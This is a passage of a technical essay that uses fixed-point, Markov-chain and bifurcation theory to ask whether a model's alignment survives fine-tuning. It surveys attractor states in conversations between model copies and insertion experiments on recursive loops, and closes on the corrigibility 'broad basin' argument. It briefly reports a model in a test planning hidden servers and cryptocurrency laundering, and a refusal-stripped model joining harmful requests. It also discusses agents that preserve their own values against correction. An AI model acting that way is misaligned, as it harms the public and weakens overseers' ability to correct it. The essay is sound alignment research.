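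The weakness is that each starting draft needs its own check, and a single near-tie between two tokens fails it. A 400-token abstract has 400 positions where this could happen. Many near-ties are harmless. If "which" and "that" score almost the same, the condition fails even though both versions of the text are aligned. Tolerating such ties would mean following every branch the text could take.

### Sampling as a Markov chain

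Many applications choose tokens at random, with probabilities that rise with the scores. These probabilities vary continuously with the model's parameters, and so does the probability of a whole text, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Random sampling makes the loop a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state.

If we limit the length of the texts, there are finitely many of them. The probability distributions over these texts form a simplex, a higher-dimensional version of a triangle with one corner for each text. One round of revision turns each distribution into another, which gives a continuous map from the simplex to itself. A fixed point of this map is a stationary distribution, one that another round of revision leaves unchanged.

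The simplex is convex, so the total index is +1 and at least one stationary distribution exists. If every token has a positive probability at every step, the model can turn any text into any other, so there is exactly one stationary distribution, and its index is +1 after every fine-tuning run.

To see how little this guarantees, sort the texts into aligned and misaligned ones. Suppose that a revision turns an aligned text into a misaligned one with probability ℓ, and a misaligned text into an aligned one with probability r. If p is the probability that the current draft is aligned, the probability after one more revision is

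f(p) = (1 − ℓ)p + r(1 − p).

Setting f(p) = p gives a long-run aligned share of r/(ℓ + r). With ℓ = 0.01 and r = 0.09, 90% of drafts are aligned in the long run. If fine-tuning swaps the two values, the share falls to 10%, even though the equilibrium exists throughout and its index stays at +1.

The map f has slope 1 − ℓ − r = 0.9, so it is a contraction with L = 0.9. Swapping ℓ and r lowers f by 0.08 everywhere. The equilibrium moves by 0.8, which is the maximum under the bound ε/(1 − L) = 0.08/0.1.

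A more useful guarantee again requires a smaller region. Suppose the loop counts as aligned if at least 80% of its drafts are aligned. The map sends 0.8 to 0.81 and 1 to 0.99, so the range from 0.8 to 1 is a trapping region with a boundary margin of 0.01. The persistence theorem then guarantees an aligned equilibrium if ℓ rises from 0.01 but stays below 0.02, although one exists for ℓ up to 0.0225. But anyone who knows ℓ and r well enough to compute the margin can compute the aligned share without the theorem.

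The margin also depends on how often the loop switches between the two kinds of text:

| Probability of leaving the aligned state | Probability of returning | Aligned share after 10 revisions of an aligned draft | Aligned share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 93% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 0.09 | 87% | 82% |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 41% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 99.1% | 10% |

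In the last two rows, switching is rare, and changing each probability by 0.0008 reverses the long-run result. A test that stops after ten revisions would barely detect the difference. If the loop never switches, every mixture of aligned and misaligned drafts is stationary. This is Kinoshita's identity map again, and introducing switching probabilities, however small, determines which mixture remains stationary.

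Continuity also guarantees less in practice than it seems to. If fine-tuning changes every score by at most 0.01, the probability of a given token changes by a factor of at most e^0.02, or about 2%, but the probability of a 200-token text can change by a factor of up to e⁴, or about 55. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, so a small change in score can move a token across the cutoff and make its probability jump to or from zero.

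The text can keep changing even when the revision process has a stationary distribution. The reviser that swaps "big" and "large" changes the draft every time, although its stationary distribution gives each version probability one half.

### A measured two-state chain

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, apply the same equation to correct and incorrect answers. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with only its previous answer in view, and repeat. Their confidence level CL is the probability that a correct answer stays correct, and their critique score CS is the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. In the notation above, ℓ = 1 − CL and r = CS, so accuracy approaches

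CS / (1 − CL + CS).

They estimated both numbers from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models and eight sets of questions. The predictions fit closely. When they set the initial accuracy to different values, the final accuracy was always about the same.

After enough rounds, accuracy therefore depends on the two probabilities and not on its starting value. With CL = 0.95 and CS = 0.2, it approaches 80% whether it starts at 60% or at 90%. If fine-tuning lowered CL to 0.9, accuracy would approach 67%. Yang and colleagues did not test such a change, since each of their loops uses one fixed model. Their formula for a whole set of questions also treats CL and CS as constant from round to round. They checked this assumption for accuracy, but it may not hold for alignment, because some aligned drafts may be far closer to misaligned ones than others are.

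### Repeated revision and paraphrasing

Wu and colleagues tested the revision loop on 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine learning conference. They asked GPT-5.5 to make each abstract clearer and more concise without changing its claims, methods or numbers, then fed the result back until it had been revised ten times. They measured each change by edit distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. A draft counted as approximately settled when two revisions in a row each had an edit distance below 2% and changed the word count by less than 3%.

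| Abstracts and decoding | Approximately settled | Reached an exact fixed point | Average revisions until then | Unchanged by the tenth revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from 2025, temperature 0 | 100% | 100% | 2.6 | 92% |
| 50 from 2025, default temperature | 100% | 94% | 4.7 | 56% |
| 15 from 2020, temperature 0 | 100% | 100% | 3.0 | 80% |

At temperature 0, the average edit distance fell from 5.9% in the first revision to 0.03% in the tenth. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared versions of ten abstracts, chose the final version every time, and judged that the meaning was preserved. Each abstract settled on its own text, so the loop has many fixed points, and the starting draft determines which one it reaches.

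All 50 abstracts reached an exact fixed point at temperature 0, yet four of them changed again in the tenth revision. A truly deterministic R would return a fixed point unchanged every time. Rounding errors probably differ slightly between calls to the model, which can reverse a near tie between two tokens. If so, these four drafts had almost no margin, and a text can stop being a fixed point without any fine-tuning.

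Paraphrasing leads to cycles instead. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models paraphrase sentences 15 times in succession. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two versions are identical, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone does not prove a cycle. The better evidence is that the even-numbered versions formed one cluster and the odd-numbered versions another.

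Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to paraphrasing being reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and the model becomes increasingly confident in a few phrasings. They found similar patterns in back-and-forth translation and in polishing text. A cycle is safe only if every text in it is aligned, and a test of only the even-numbered rounds would miss a problem in the odd ones.

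### Conversations between copies

In a conversation, a model replies to the whole transcript, which grows with every message, so the transcript never returns to an earlier state. Only features of the recent messages, such as topic or style, can settle. When conversations repeatedly settle into the same pattern, researchers call that pattern an attractor, mostly by analogy with the mathematical term.

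The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model's release. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as that they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote spiritual or poetic messages, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Some ended in emoji or empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript in 200 such conversations. Anthropic named this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that it had emerged without intentional training for it.

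The end state depended on the loop's rules as well as the model. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually stopped after about seven turns, before any spiritual content appeared. A conversation can also end harmlessly after containing harmful content. The same shift to spiritual content appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated alignment tests, some of which assigned the model harmful tasks. In one of these tests, Claude Opus 4 began by planning a network of hidden servers and cryptocurrency laundering, and finished with Buddhist-style verse.

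*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a 2025 essay, offers the explanation that a bias too slight to notice in one reply becomes extreme when a model keeps building on its own output. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) studied this kind of drift by passing texts along chains of models and tracking how toxic, positive, difficult and long they became. It found attractors that depended on the model and the instructions, among other factors.

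The bound for contractions gives a rough estimate of this effect. If 90% of a conversation's tone carries over from one message to the next, a bias of 0.01 per message eventually shifts the tone by 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. Fine-tuning could therefore change each reply imperceptibly and still change the end of a long conversation.

Spiritual bliss also occurs in models other than Claude, but it is not universal. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports on seven models that each held five 60-message conversations with a copy of themselves. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the state before the halfway point and stayed in it. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 mostly did not reach it.

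Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested whether these conversations made the models safer. They placed a finished conversation in a model's context and then sent harmful requests. The share of safe responses rose in every model that had room to improve, and it rose more after conversations that ended in spiritual bliss. However, those conversations came mostly from different models than the rest, so the difference may be due to the models. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer, which suggests the spiritual content may not matter much.

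Debates between copies of a model reach end states that differ from model to model. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, assigned two copies of a model to opposite sides of 20 controversial topics, for 20 turns each. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content, and removed the differences due to topic. Conversations by different models started with similar lists and became less similar over time.

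To measure the separation, Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbor by the spread of the model's own endpoints. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and they interpret scores above 1 as separation. But the score cannot be below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups of points already includes the spread of both. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2, and half of the scores are below that. Two other results are more convincing evidence of separation. Repeated runs with different random seeds ended in similar areas, and the models still moved apart when Ko and Geiping removed the opposing roles.

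When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku changed little and drew its partners toward its own style, which included commenting on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. The end state of a mixed conversation therefore depends on both models, so fine-tuning either one could change it.

### Pushing a loop off course

Inserting text partway through a loop tests how stable its end state is. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) did this with GPT-4o mini in loops of 30 steps and grouped the texts into clusters by similarity. In loops that add each output to a growing transcript, inserting about 40 tokens of text written to blend in was enough to make half of the runs end in a different cluster from an undisturbed run.

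That number is larger than the effect of the insertion alone. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters 35% of the time because the model samples tokens at random. After Kaplanski subtracted this baseline, the largest effect was about 32 percentage points, with 400 inserted tokens.

How often an insertion had a lasting effect depended on how much of the history the model saw. When it saw only the last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens moved 36% of runs out of their original cluster and kept them out through the last step. Only about 16% stayed in the cluster the insertion first moved them to. When the model saw the full history, the share that left and stayed out passed 50% at about 400 tokens and reached 75–80% by 1,500. The loop with the 12,000-character limit therefore seemed stable partly because the inserted text had usually dropped out of the model's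 view before the end.

These experiments measure resistance to a change of state, with the same model running the loop before and after the disturbance. Fine-tuning changes the map at every step, so a loop that recovers from 400 inserted tokens may still settle somewhere else after a small change in parameters.

### The same loop before and after training

Almost all the evidence so far concerns where a fixed model settles. Testing whether that behavior persists requires running the same loop on a model before and after its parameters change.

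Wang and colleagues came close to testing the effect of fine-tuning when they alternated between GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B from round to round. The two-step cycle remained. Switching models is a much larger change than most fine-tuning, so the cycle is very robust. But it persists because the task is reversible, and a model would presumably cycle just as readily between two paraphrases of a dangerous instruction.

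Other end states do change from one Claude model to the next. Anthropic repeated its experiment for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, with 200 conversations per model. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the results, 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 ended in spiritual bliss, but none did for the models tested from version 4.5 on. Among conversations between copies of Sonnet 4.6, 66% shrank to single emoji, and 55% of those between copies of Mythos Preview became circular discussions about being unable to end the conversation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did find bliss in Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic's comparison did not include that model, and their definition of bliss includes messages that have shrunk to symbols. These releases may also differ in much more than fine-tuning.

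A closer comparison uses OLMo, an open family of models whose developers publish checkpoints, or saved copies of the parameters, from different stages of training. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, an informal study, ran the same 30-turn conversation on several of these checkpoints, with five runs for each:

- After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the instruct model fell into exact two-step cycles of empty assistant phrases by turn 11 at the latest.
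- After preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, its conversations included programming tutorials and fantasy stories that kept progressing.
- In later reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, early checkpoints discussed subjects such as physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had dwindled to short meditative messages.

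So further training can replace a model's end state more than once. Five runs is a small sample, given how often Kaplanski's undisturbed runs differed, but chance is unlikely to explain a change from verbatim repetition to varied stories. These training stages are far more extensive than a typical customer's fine-tuning, so the study does not establish how large a change to the model would alter its end state.

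A model can also lose its alignment while the attractor survives. In *What happens when we remove safety-conscious refusal tendencies from a model*, an open model and a version altered to stop refusing drifted into similar farewells after a neutral opening. When the opening invited them to cause harm, the original raised safety concerns, but the altered version joined in. An evaluator who checked only the neutral conversation would have missed the loss of alignment.

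Training can also be a step in the loop, in which case the state that settles is the model's parameters rather than a text. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a trait such as sycophancy, fine-tuned the next model on its outputs, and repeated the process. With supervised fine-tuning, the trait mostly faded or stayed constant, and rarely grew stronger.

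## Fine-tuning as a path through parameter space

A training run changes a model's parameters in separate jumps, often thousands of them. The index stays constant when a map deforms continuously, so one might object that it has no bearing on training. But the persistence theorem only compares the map before fine-tuning with the map after it. Let θ₀ and θ₁ be the parameters before and after. For each t from 0 to 1, the parameters

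θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁

lie on the straight line between them and define a model. If a model's map depends continuously on its parameters, the maps along this line form a homotopy from the old map to the new one. The index is the same at both ends as long as no fixed point touches the boundary of the region anywhere along the line.

Most networks meet the continuity condition, because they combine sums, products and continuous activation functions. One exception is a network that routes each token to a few of many sub-networks, since a tiny change in the parameters can change which sub-networks process the token.

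The boundary condition fails more easily. In the cubic example, it fails once the upward shift reaches 0.052. Jumping straight to a shift of 0.06 doesn't help, because the aligned equilibrium doesn't exist at that shift.

A detour during training does not harm the final model if later steps correct it. Suppose the heater setting b in the house example rises from 10 to 12 during training, and later steps bring it back to 10.5. The equilibrium rises to 24 degrees, outside the comfortable range, and then returns to 21. The equilibrium stays within the range along the straight line from b = 10 to b = 10.5, so the index is the same before and after training.

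### Ways to lose an equilibrium

An equilibrium can drift out of the aligned region without any change in its character. It can also vanish or become unstable at a bifurcation, which happens when an eigenvalue of Df reaches absolute value 1. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, list the simplest map for each type, with an adjustable parameter μ. Three of the types matter most here:

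| Bifurcation | Critical eigenvalue | Simplest map | What happens | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle-node | +1 | x + μ − x² | As μ falls to 0, a stable equilibrium at √μ meets an unstable one at −√μ, and both vanish | +1 and −1 cancel |
| Period doubling | −1 | −(1 + μ)x + x³ | As μ rises above 0, the equilibrium at 0 becomes unstable and the state alternates between √μ and −√μ | Stays +1 |
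| Hopf, or Neimark–Sacker for maps | A complex pair | (1 + μ)x − ‖x‖²x, then a rotation in the plane | As μ rises above 0, the state circles the equilibrium at distance √μ | Stays +1 |

Of these three bifurcations, only the saddle-node removes an equilibrium, and it is the only one at which det(I − Df) reaches zero. A boundary margin can therefore rule out the loss of the last equilibrium in a region, but the other two bifurcations can happen inside the region with the margin intact.

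Some changes don't show up in any eigenvalue. *Bifurcations from Weight Space* (Göbel and Cheng, 2026) describes global bifurcations, in which trajectories leaving one saddle come to land exactly on another saddle, or back on the same one. Trajectories through the state space then rearrange, and starting states can end up somewhere new, while every equilibrium keeps its stability.

A saddle-node is also easy to miss in tests. At a shift of 0.06, the cubic map has lost its two lower equilibria, but near 0.327 it moves the state by only 0.008 per step. A state that starts at 0.2 takes ten steps to reach 0.357 and another eleven to reach 0.858. A solver that stops when a step is shorter than 0.01 would stop near 0.31 and report an equilibrium that no longer exists. Researchers call such a slow region the ghost of the vanished pair. Farid's review, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical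 Systems* (2026), cites work that traces abrupt learning after a long plateau in recurrent networks to such a ghost.

### Bifurcations during training

A recurrent network applies the same map to its internal state at every time step, so it can have equilibria, and training can create or destroy them. Hazelden and Shea-Brown trained one such network on two objectives at once. It had to settle at one of two equilibria from some starting states and into a repeating orbit from others. The network learned the equilibria near training step 8,800, when new equilibria appeared through bifurcations and the loss on the equilibrium objective dropped abruptly. The loss on the orbit objective rose at the same time and stayed high for much longer. The network eventually learned both objectives, so a lack of capacity does not explain the conflict.

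Their explanation starts from how strongly the internal state responds to a change in the parameters. Near a bifurcation, disturbances in one direction of the state space barely decay from step to step, so their effects pile up and this direction dominates the response. Training then moves the state almost entirely along it. Let a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly each objective's error points along this direction. The loss of objective m then changes at a rate of about

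−c · aₘ(a₁ + a₂),

where c is positive. If a₁ = 3 and a₂ = −1, the first loss falls at a rate of 6c while the second rises at a rate of 2c. In the experiment, the formula predicted the signs of the main loss changes near isolated bifurcations.

Fine-tuning usually leaves the original safety objective out of the loss. If the second objective were the one left out, only a₁ would remain in the bracket, and the second loss would rise at a rate of 3c. Applying this result to fine-tuning is an extrapolation from small recurrent networks. Hazelden and Shea-Brown also caution that their theory is local and that a jump in the loss doesn't necessarily mean a bifurcation has occurred.

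*Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023), an earlier paper, supports the link between bifurcations and sudden changes in training. It proves that, in one class of recurrent networks, certain bifurcations make the loss gradient tend to infinity or zero. It also finds that one training technique completely avoids some types of bifurcation. A guarantee might therefore restrict the training method as well as the size of the change.

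In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) mapped saddle-node bifurcations by changing the input to a trained network while keeping its parameters fixed. The network has 100 units and decides whether a signal is positive or negative. As the signal went from −0.15 to 0.15, four saddle-nodes occurred between −0.015 and 0.020. Two each created a pair of equilibria, one stable and one unstable, and the other two each removed such a pair. The two equilibria that represent the decisions survived throughout, but the set of starting states leading to each one changed. This is direct evidence about inputs, not fine-tuning. However, each unit adds up its inputs, so a training step that changed a unit's constant input would affect it in the same way as a change in the signal.

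The size of a change in the training data is also a poor predictor of the size of the change in the parameters. Göbel and Cheng trained a small network to forecast a physical system, then fine-tuned copies of it on slightly different versions of that system. The weights changed fastest where the system was close to a bifurcation. For the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, the fastest change came at a parameter value of 24.51, just before two equilibria lose their stability at 24.74. Göbel and Cheng measured this on weights smoothed by a second network, because noise dominates the raw differences. A class of runs defined by a limit on how far the new data may differ from the old would therefore need a separate limit on how far the parameters may move.

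In some equilibrium networks, a path through parameter space can create new equilibria once it crosses a known threshold. *Critical Organization of p-Adic Deep Neural Networks* (Zúñiga-Galindo, 2026) studies networks whose neurons form a tree. As long as the steepest slope of the activation function times the strength of the connections is below 1, the equilibrium is unique and changes in a controlled way with the parameters. Exceeding 1 doesn't always create new equilibria, but in one family of networks it creates many. Each of N groups of neurons can then be positive, negative or silent, which gives 3ᴺ equilibria, of which 2ᴺ are stable. With four groups, 16 of the 81 equilibria are stable. By the determinant formula, 41 of the 81 have index +1 and 40 have index −1, so the indices still add up to +1.

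### Gradient descent as a map

Training itself iterates the map

g(θ) = θ − δ∇L(θ).

As *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out, its fixed points (the critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero) do not depend on the step size δ. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives the derivative of g as I − δH. Then I − Dg = δH, and since δ is positive, the index of a regular fixed point is

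sign of det H.

Each direction in which the loss curves downward contributes a factor of −1 to the index. A minimum therefore has index +1, but so does a saddle with two such directions.

The step size does not affect the index, but it determines whether training settles. A minimum is stable if δ times the largest curvature is below 2. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works out what happens beyond this limit for the loss (θ² − 1)²/4, which has minima at −1 and 1 and a maximum between them:

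| Step size δ | What training does |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Settles at 1 or −1 |
| 1 to 1.236 | Alternates between two values around one minimum |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | Cycles through 4, 8, 16 and more values |
| 1.302 to 1.598 | Moves mostly chaotically around one minimum |
| 1.598 to 2 | Can cross from one minimum's side to the other |
| Above 2 | Diverges, except from special starting points |

Both minima have index +1 in every row. If only the minimum at 1 were aligned, the theorem would correctly imply that an aligned equilibrium exists, even while training moved back and forth between the two sides.

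Even when both minima are stable, moving in discrete steps can also change which one training reaches. With δ = 0.5, a run that starts at 1.8 jumps to −0.216 and then settles at −1, whereas continuous descent from 1.8 would stop at 1. Such jumps do not invalidate the index.

Real networks often train close to the limit of stability. Gan describes experiments in which the largest curvature rises to about 2/δ and then stays near that value while the loss keeps falling over the long run. Farid trained a small transformer on its full dataset at every step and found that its loss alternated from one step to the next. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) constructs a function whose critical points are exactly the fixed points and two-step cycles of gradient descent, so degree theory could apply to both. Most training, however, uses a different random batch at each step, so the map changes every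 time and the index can describe only an average over batches.

### Adding a loss and replacing one

Consider a model with a single parameter θ. Its original loss is θ²/2, which has its minimum at 0, and fine-tuning adds a second loss that pulls θ toward 1:

θ²/2 + λ(θ − 1)²/2.

The gradient is (1 + λ)θ − λ, so the minimum is at λ/(1 + λ), which moves from 0 toward 1 as λ grows. The Hessian is 1 + λ, which is always positive, so the index stays +1.

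| Weight λ on the new loss | Minimum | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | +1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | +1 |

Suppose the model is aligned when θ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The equilibrium leaves this region at λ = 0.25, and the region's index then drops from +1 to 0. The theorem guarantees an aligned equilibrium only up to a somewhat smaller λ. The original gradient has size 0.2 at both ends of the region, and the new loss changes it by 0.8λ at one end and 1.2λ at the other. The guarantee therefore holds while 1.2λ is below 0.2, or λ is below about 0.167. The step size multiplies both sides of this comparison, so it cancels.

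Mixing some of the original training data into the fine-tuning data has this form. Fine-tuning usually replaces the original loss instead, here with (θ − 1)²/2, whose minimum is at 1. The gradient at 0.2 then changes by 1, from 0.2 to −0.8, which is five times the margin.

Scaling down the new loss does not bring the change in gradient below the margin. If we multiply the loss by 0.001, its gradient at 0.2 becomes −0.0008, and the change is 0.2008, still above the margin of 0.2. The same is true in any number of dimensions. The old gradient points outward on every side of the old minimum, so it takes every direction somewhere on the boundary. If the new loss slopes one way across the region, its gradient points opposite to the old one at some boundary point, where the two differ by the sum of their lengths. That sum is more than the length of the old gradient, which is at least the margin.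 More generally, any new loss without a critical point in the region must change the gradient by more than the margin somewhere on the boundary, because otherwise the theorem would guarantee a critical point.

A replacement can pass the test only if the new loss has an equilibrium in the aligned region. Otherwise, the best guarantee is that the run stops before leaving that region. With the loss (θ − 1)²/2 and δ = 0.01, a run that starts at 0 reaches 0.198 after 22 steps and leaves the aligned region at step 23. In general, a run of n steps moves the parameters by at most nδ times the largest gradient along the way. This bound requires neither topology nor an equilibrium.

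Restoring the original loss after fine-tuning may not restore the original model. Take the loss with minima at −1 and 1, let −1 be aligned, and suppose that fine-tuning adds a tilt of −0.4θ. The minimum near −1 disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation once the tilt's magnitude exceeds about 0.385, so training with small steps moves θ to about 1.16. If developers then remove the tilt, the aligned minimum exists again with index +1, but θ settles at 1. Adding and removing the tilt leaves the equilibria of the original loss unchanged but changes which one training reaches, because each run starts from the parameters where the last one stopped.

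### Valleys of minima

Large networks rarely have isolated minima because they have far more parameters than training examples. Gan notes that their minima form continuous valleys along which the loss stays constant. The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along the valley, so its determinant is zero and no point there is regular. The index therefore applies only to the valley as a whole, and any aligned region that cuts across the valley has zero margin.

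A valley can also have index 0 even if it attracts from all sides. For example, the loss (r² − 1)²/4 in the plane, where r is the distance from the origin, has a circle of minima at r = 1. In the ring-shaped region between r = 0.5 and r = 1.5, the gradient points away from the origin on the outer edge and toward it on the inner edge, and it makes one counterclockwise turn around each. The index of a region with a hole is the number of turns on the outer edge minus the number on the inner edge, so here it is 1 − 1 = 0. This matches the Euler characteristic of a circle, which is also 0. The maximum at the origin has index +1, which accounts for the gradient's one turn on the outer edge.

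When the index is 0, a small disturbance can remove every equilibrium. Suppose we add ε(−y, x), a field that points around the circle, to the gradient. The original gradient points toward or away from the center, at right angles to this field, so the two cannot cancel. However small ε is, no equilibrium remains in the ring and the parameters circulate forever. With ε = 0.01 and step size δ = 0.1, half a turn takes about 3,100 steps. If half of the circle is aligned, training moves slowly from aligned models to misaligned ones and back, while the original loss stays close to its minimum.

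A disturbance that is the gradient of some function V cannot do this if V is small enough. Adding V to the loss gives a new loss, which must reach a lowest value somewhere on the closed ring. The original loss is 0 on the circle of minima and at least 0.14 on the ring's edges. If V stays between −0.07 and 0.07, the new loss is at most 0.07 on the circle and more than 0.07 on the edges. The lowest point therefore lies between the edges, where the gradient must be zero. By the same argument, any valley with higher loss all around it keeps a minimum as long as the loss changes by less than half the height of the surrounding walls.

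However, the equilibrium that survives can be anywhere along the valley. Adding a small multiple of x to the loss leaves a minimum near (−1, 0) and a saddle near (1, 0), with indices +1 and −1. Subtracting it swaps their positions. If only one side of the circle is aligned, an arbitrarily small change to the gradient determines whether the surviving minimum is aligned.

Marraffa and colleagues found the same arrangement among the internal states of a 256-unit recurrent network that stores an angle. They show that the ring of slow states other researchers had described as the network's memory contains only two true equilibria, one stable and one unstable, joined by two trajectories. They point out that this loop survives small perturbations, while a continuous line of equilibria would not.

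Some updates used in real training are not gradients. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examine a common reinforcement learning update that discounts future rewards but omits one of the discount factors in the exact gradient. If an update is a gradient, the effect of θ₂ on its first component must equal the effect of θ₁ on its second. In their two-parameter example, these effects differ at every θ whenever the discount factor is below 1, so the update is not the gradient of any function. In another example, the update leads toward the worst possible behavior under both the discounted and the undiscounted objective. With a discount factor of 1, the update is a gradient.

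Random batches can have a similar effect. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017) models the combination of gradient and noise as a gradient plus a circulating force. In its two-dimensional example, a weak force shifts the most likely parameters slightly away from the minima, and a strong one makes training circle a saddle. Rescaling the gradient, as the optimizer Adam does, does not move equilibria on its own, because multiplying a gradient by an invertible matrix gives zero only where the gradient was already zero.

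Even when the loss function stays the same and training has no noise, finite steps can move a model along a valley. Gan proves that when training oscillates across a valley at the limit of stability, it also drifts along the valley toward lower curvature. For the loss (xy − 1)²/2, every point with xy = 1 is a minimum and the curvature there is x² + y², so the drift brings x and y closer together. If the model's answer to some prompt outside the training data depended only on x, the drift would change that answer even though the model fit its training data equally well before and after.

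### The topology of the neurons

Under certain conditions, training preserves one topological structure exactly. In their work on topological invariance, Yang and colleagues treat each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights. They assume that the learning rule is the same for every neuron, so swapping two neurons before a training step has the same effect as swapping them afterwards. They also assume that changing the weights by some amount changes the gradient by at most K times that amount. For gradient descent, K is the largest curvature of the loss.

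Under these assumptions, two neurons at distance d receive updates that differ by at most δKd. To see why, compare the network with a copy in which the two neurons are swapped. The weights of the two networks differ by √2·d, so their gradients differ by at most K√2·d. The copy's gradient is the original with the two neurons' entries swapped, so this difference equals √2 times the gap between those entries. The gap is therefore at most Kd, and multiplying by δ gives the bound on the updates. After the step, the distance between the neurons is between (1 − δK)d and (1 + δK)d.

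If δ is below the critical value 1/K, the lower limit is positive, so different neurons cannot merge. Identical neurons cannot separate at any learning rate, because the upper limit is zero when d is zero. Each step below the critical rate is therefore a homeomorphism of the set of neurons, meaning a continuous map with a continuous inverse. This preserves the number of connected pieces, loops and cavities in the set. Above the critical rate, neurons can merge, which simplifies the network. Yang and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that also covers Adam.

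The invariant contains almost no information about behavior. A real network's neurons form a finite set of separate points, and the only topological property of such a set is the number of points. Any two networks with 1,000 distinct neurons of the same kind therefore have the same topology, even if one refuses every dangerous request and the other complies. For example, flipping the sign of every outgoing weight in a network's last hidden layer flips the sign of its output scores, apart from any constant term, but leaves the number of distinct neurons unchanged.

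The paper's experiments also show that a network's behavior can change almost completely while the invariant stays the same. Yang and colleagues arranged a network's neurons on a sphere and trained the network to recognize handwritten digits. At a small learning rate, it went from an untrained state to substantial accuracy while its measured topology remained that of a sphere.

The condition on the learning rate is also hard to meet. The critical value 1/K is half of 2/K, the rate above which a minimum becomes unstable. When the largest curvature stays near 2/δ, as in the experiments Gan describes, training runs at about twice the critical rate, and the theorem no longer rules out neurons merging.

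## The argument that alignment corrects itself

In every training map so far, the model has had no part in choosing how it changes. Some alignment researchers expect advanced AI systems to help find their own flaws and design their successors. They argue that a nearly aligned system would use this role to become more aligned, so small errors would shrink with each revision.

### The broad basin

The best-known version of the argument is in Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). In Christiano's broad sense, an agent is corrigible if it helps people notice and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their preferences, so an agent with a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences passes the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these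 only roughly, it can predict that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. A neighborhood of imperfect agents therefore converges on the same point, and Christiano calls this neighborhood a broad basin of attraction.

The argument depends on why an agent is corrigible. Christiano has in mind an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it switch off when told to. If an agent instead accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with the overseer, a slight difference in those goals can make the two adversaries. Christiano concedes that some small changes to a mind would destroy its corrigibility, so designers would have to make such changes unlikely. He describes the argument as "not at all formal".

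*Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* extends the claim to any sufficiently capable agent that starts close enough to alignment. Such an agent has to accept four propositions:

- Fallible people engineered its goals, so the goals may be wrong. It cannot use those goals to judge whether to replace them, because they will always favor themselves.
- People would want its goals to match theirs.
- Any mismatch is a design flaw that someone should correct.
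- What people want comes before what it wants.

The essay suggests that GPT-4 was already inside the basin, because it answered yes when asked whether people would want an AI to correct goals that differ from theirs. That answer is good evidence that GPT-4 knew what people want. But a selfish system could give the same answer, so it does little to show that GPT-4 would put people's wishes first.

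### Values in, revised values out

We can write the argument as a map F that takes the agent's values v to its values F(v) after one round of revision. For simplicity, let values be single numbers, and let h be the overseer's values.

An agent that always preserves its values has F(v) = v. This is Kinoshita's identity map, so the slightest steady push determines where the agent ends up. A corrigible agent closes some share c of the gap in each round:

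F(v) = v + c(h − v).

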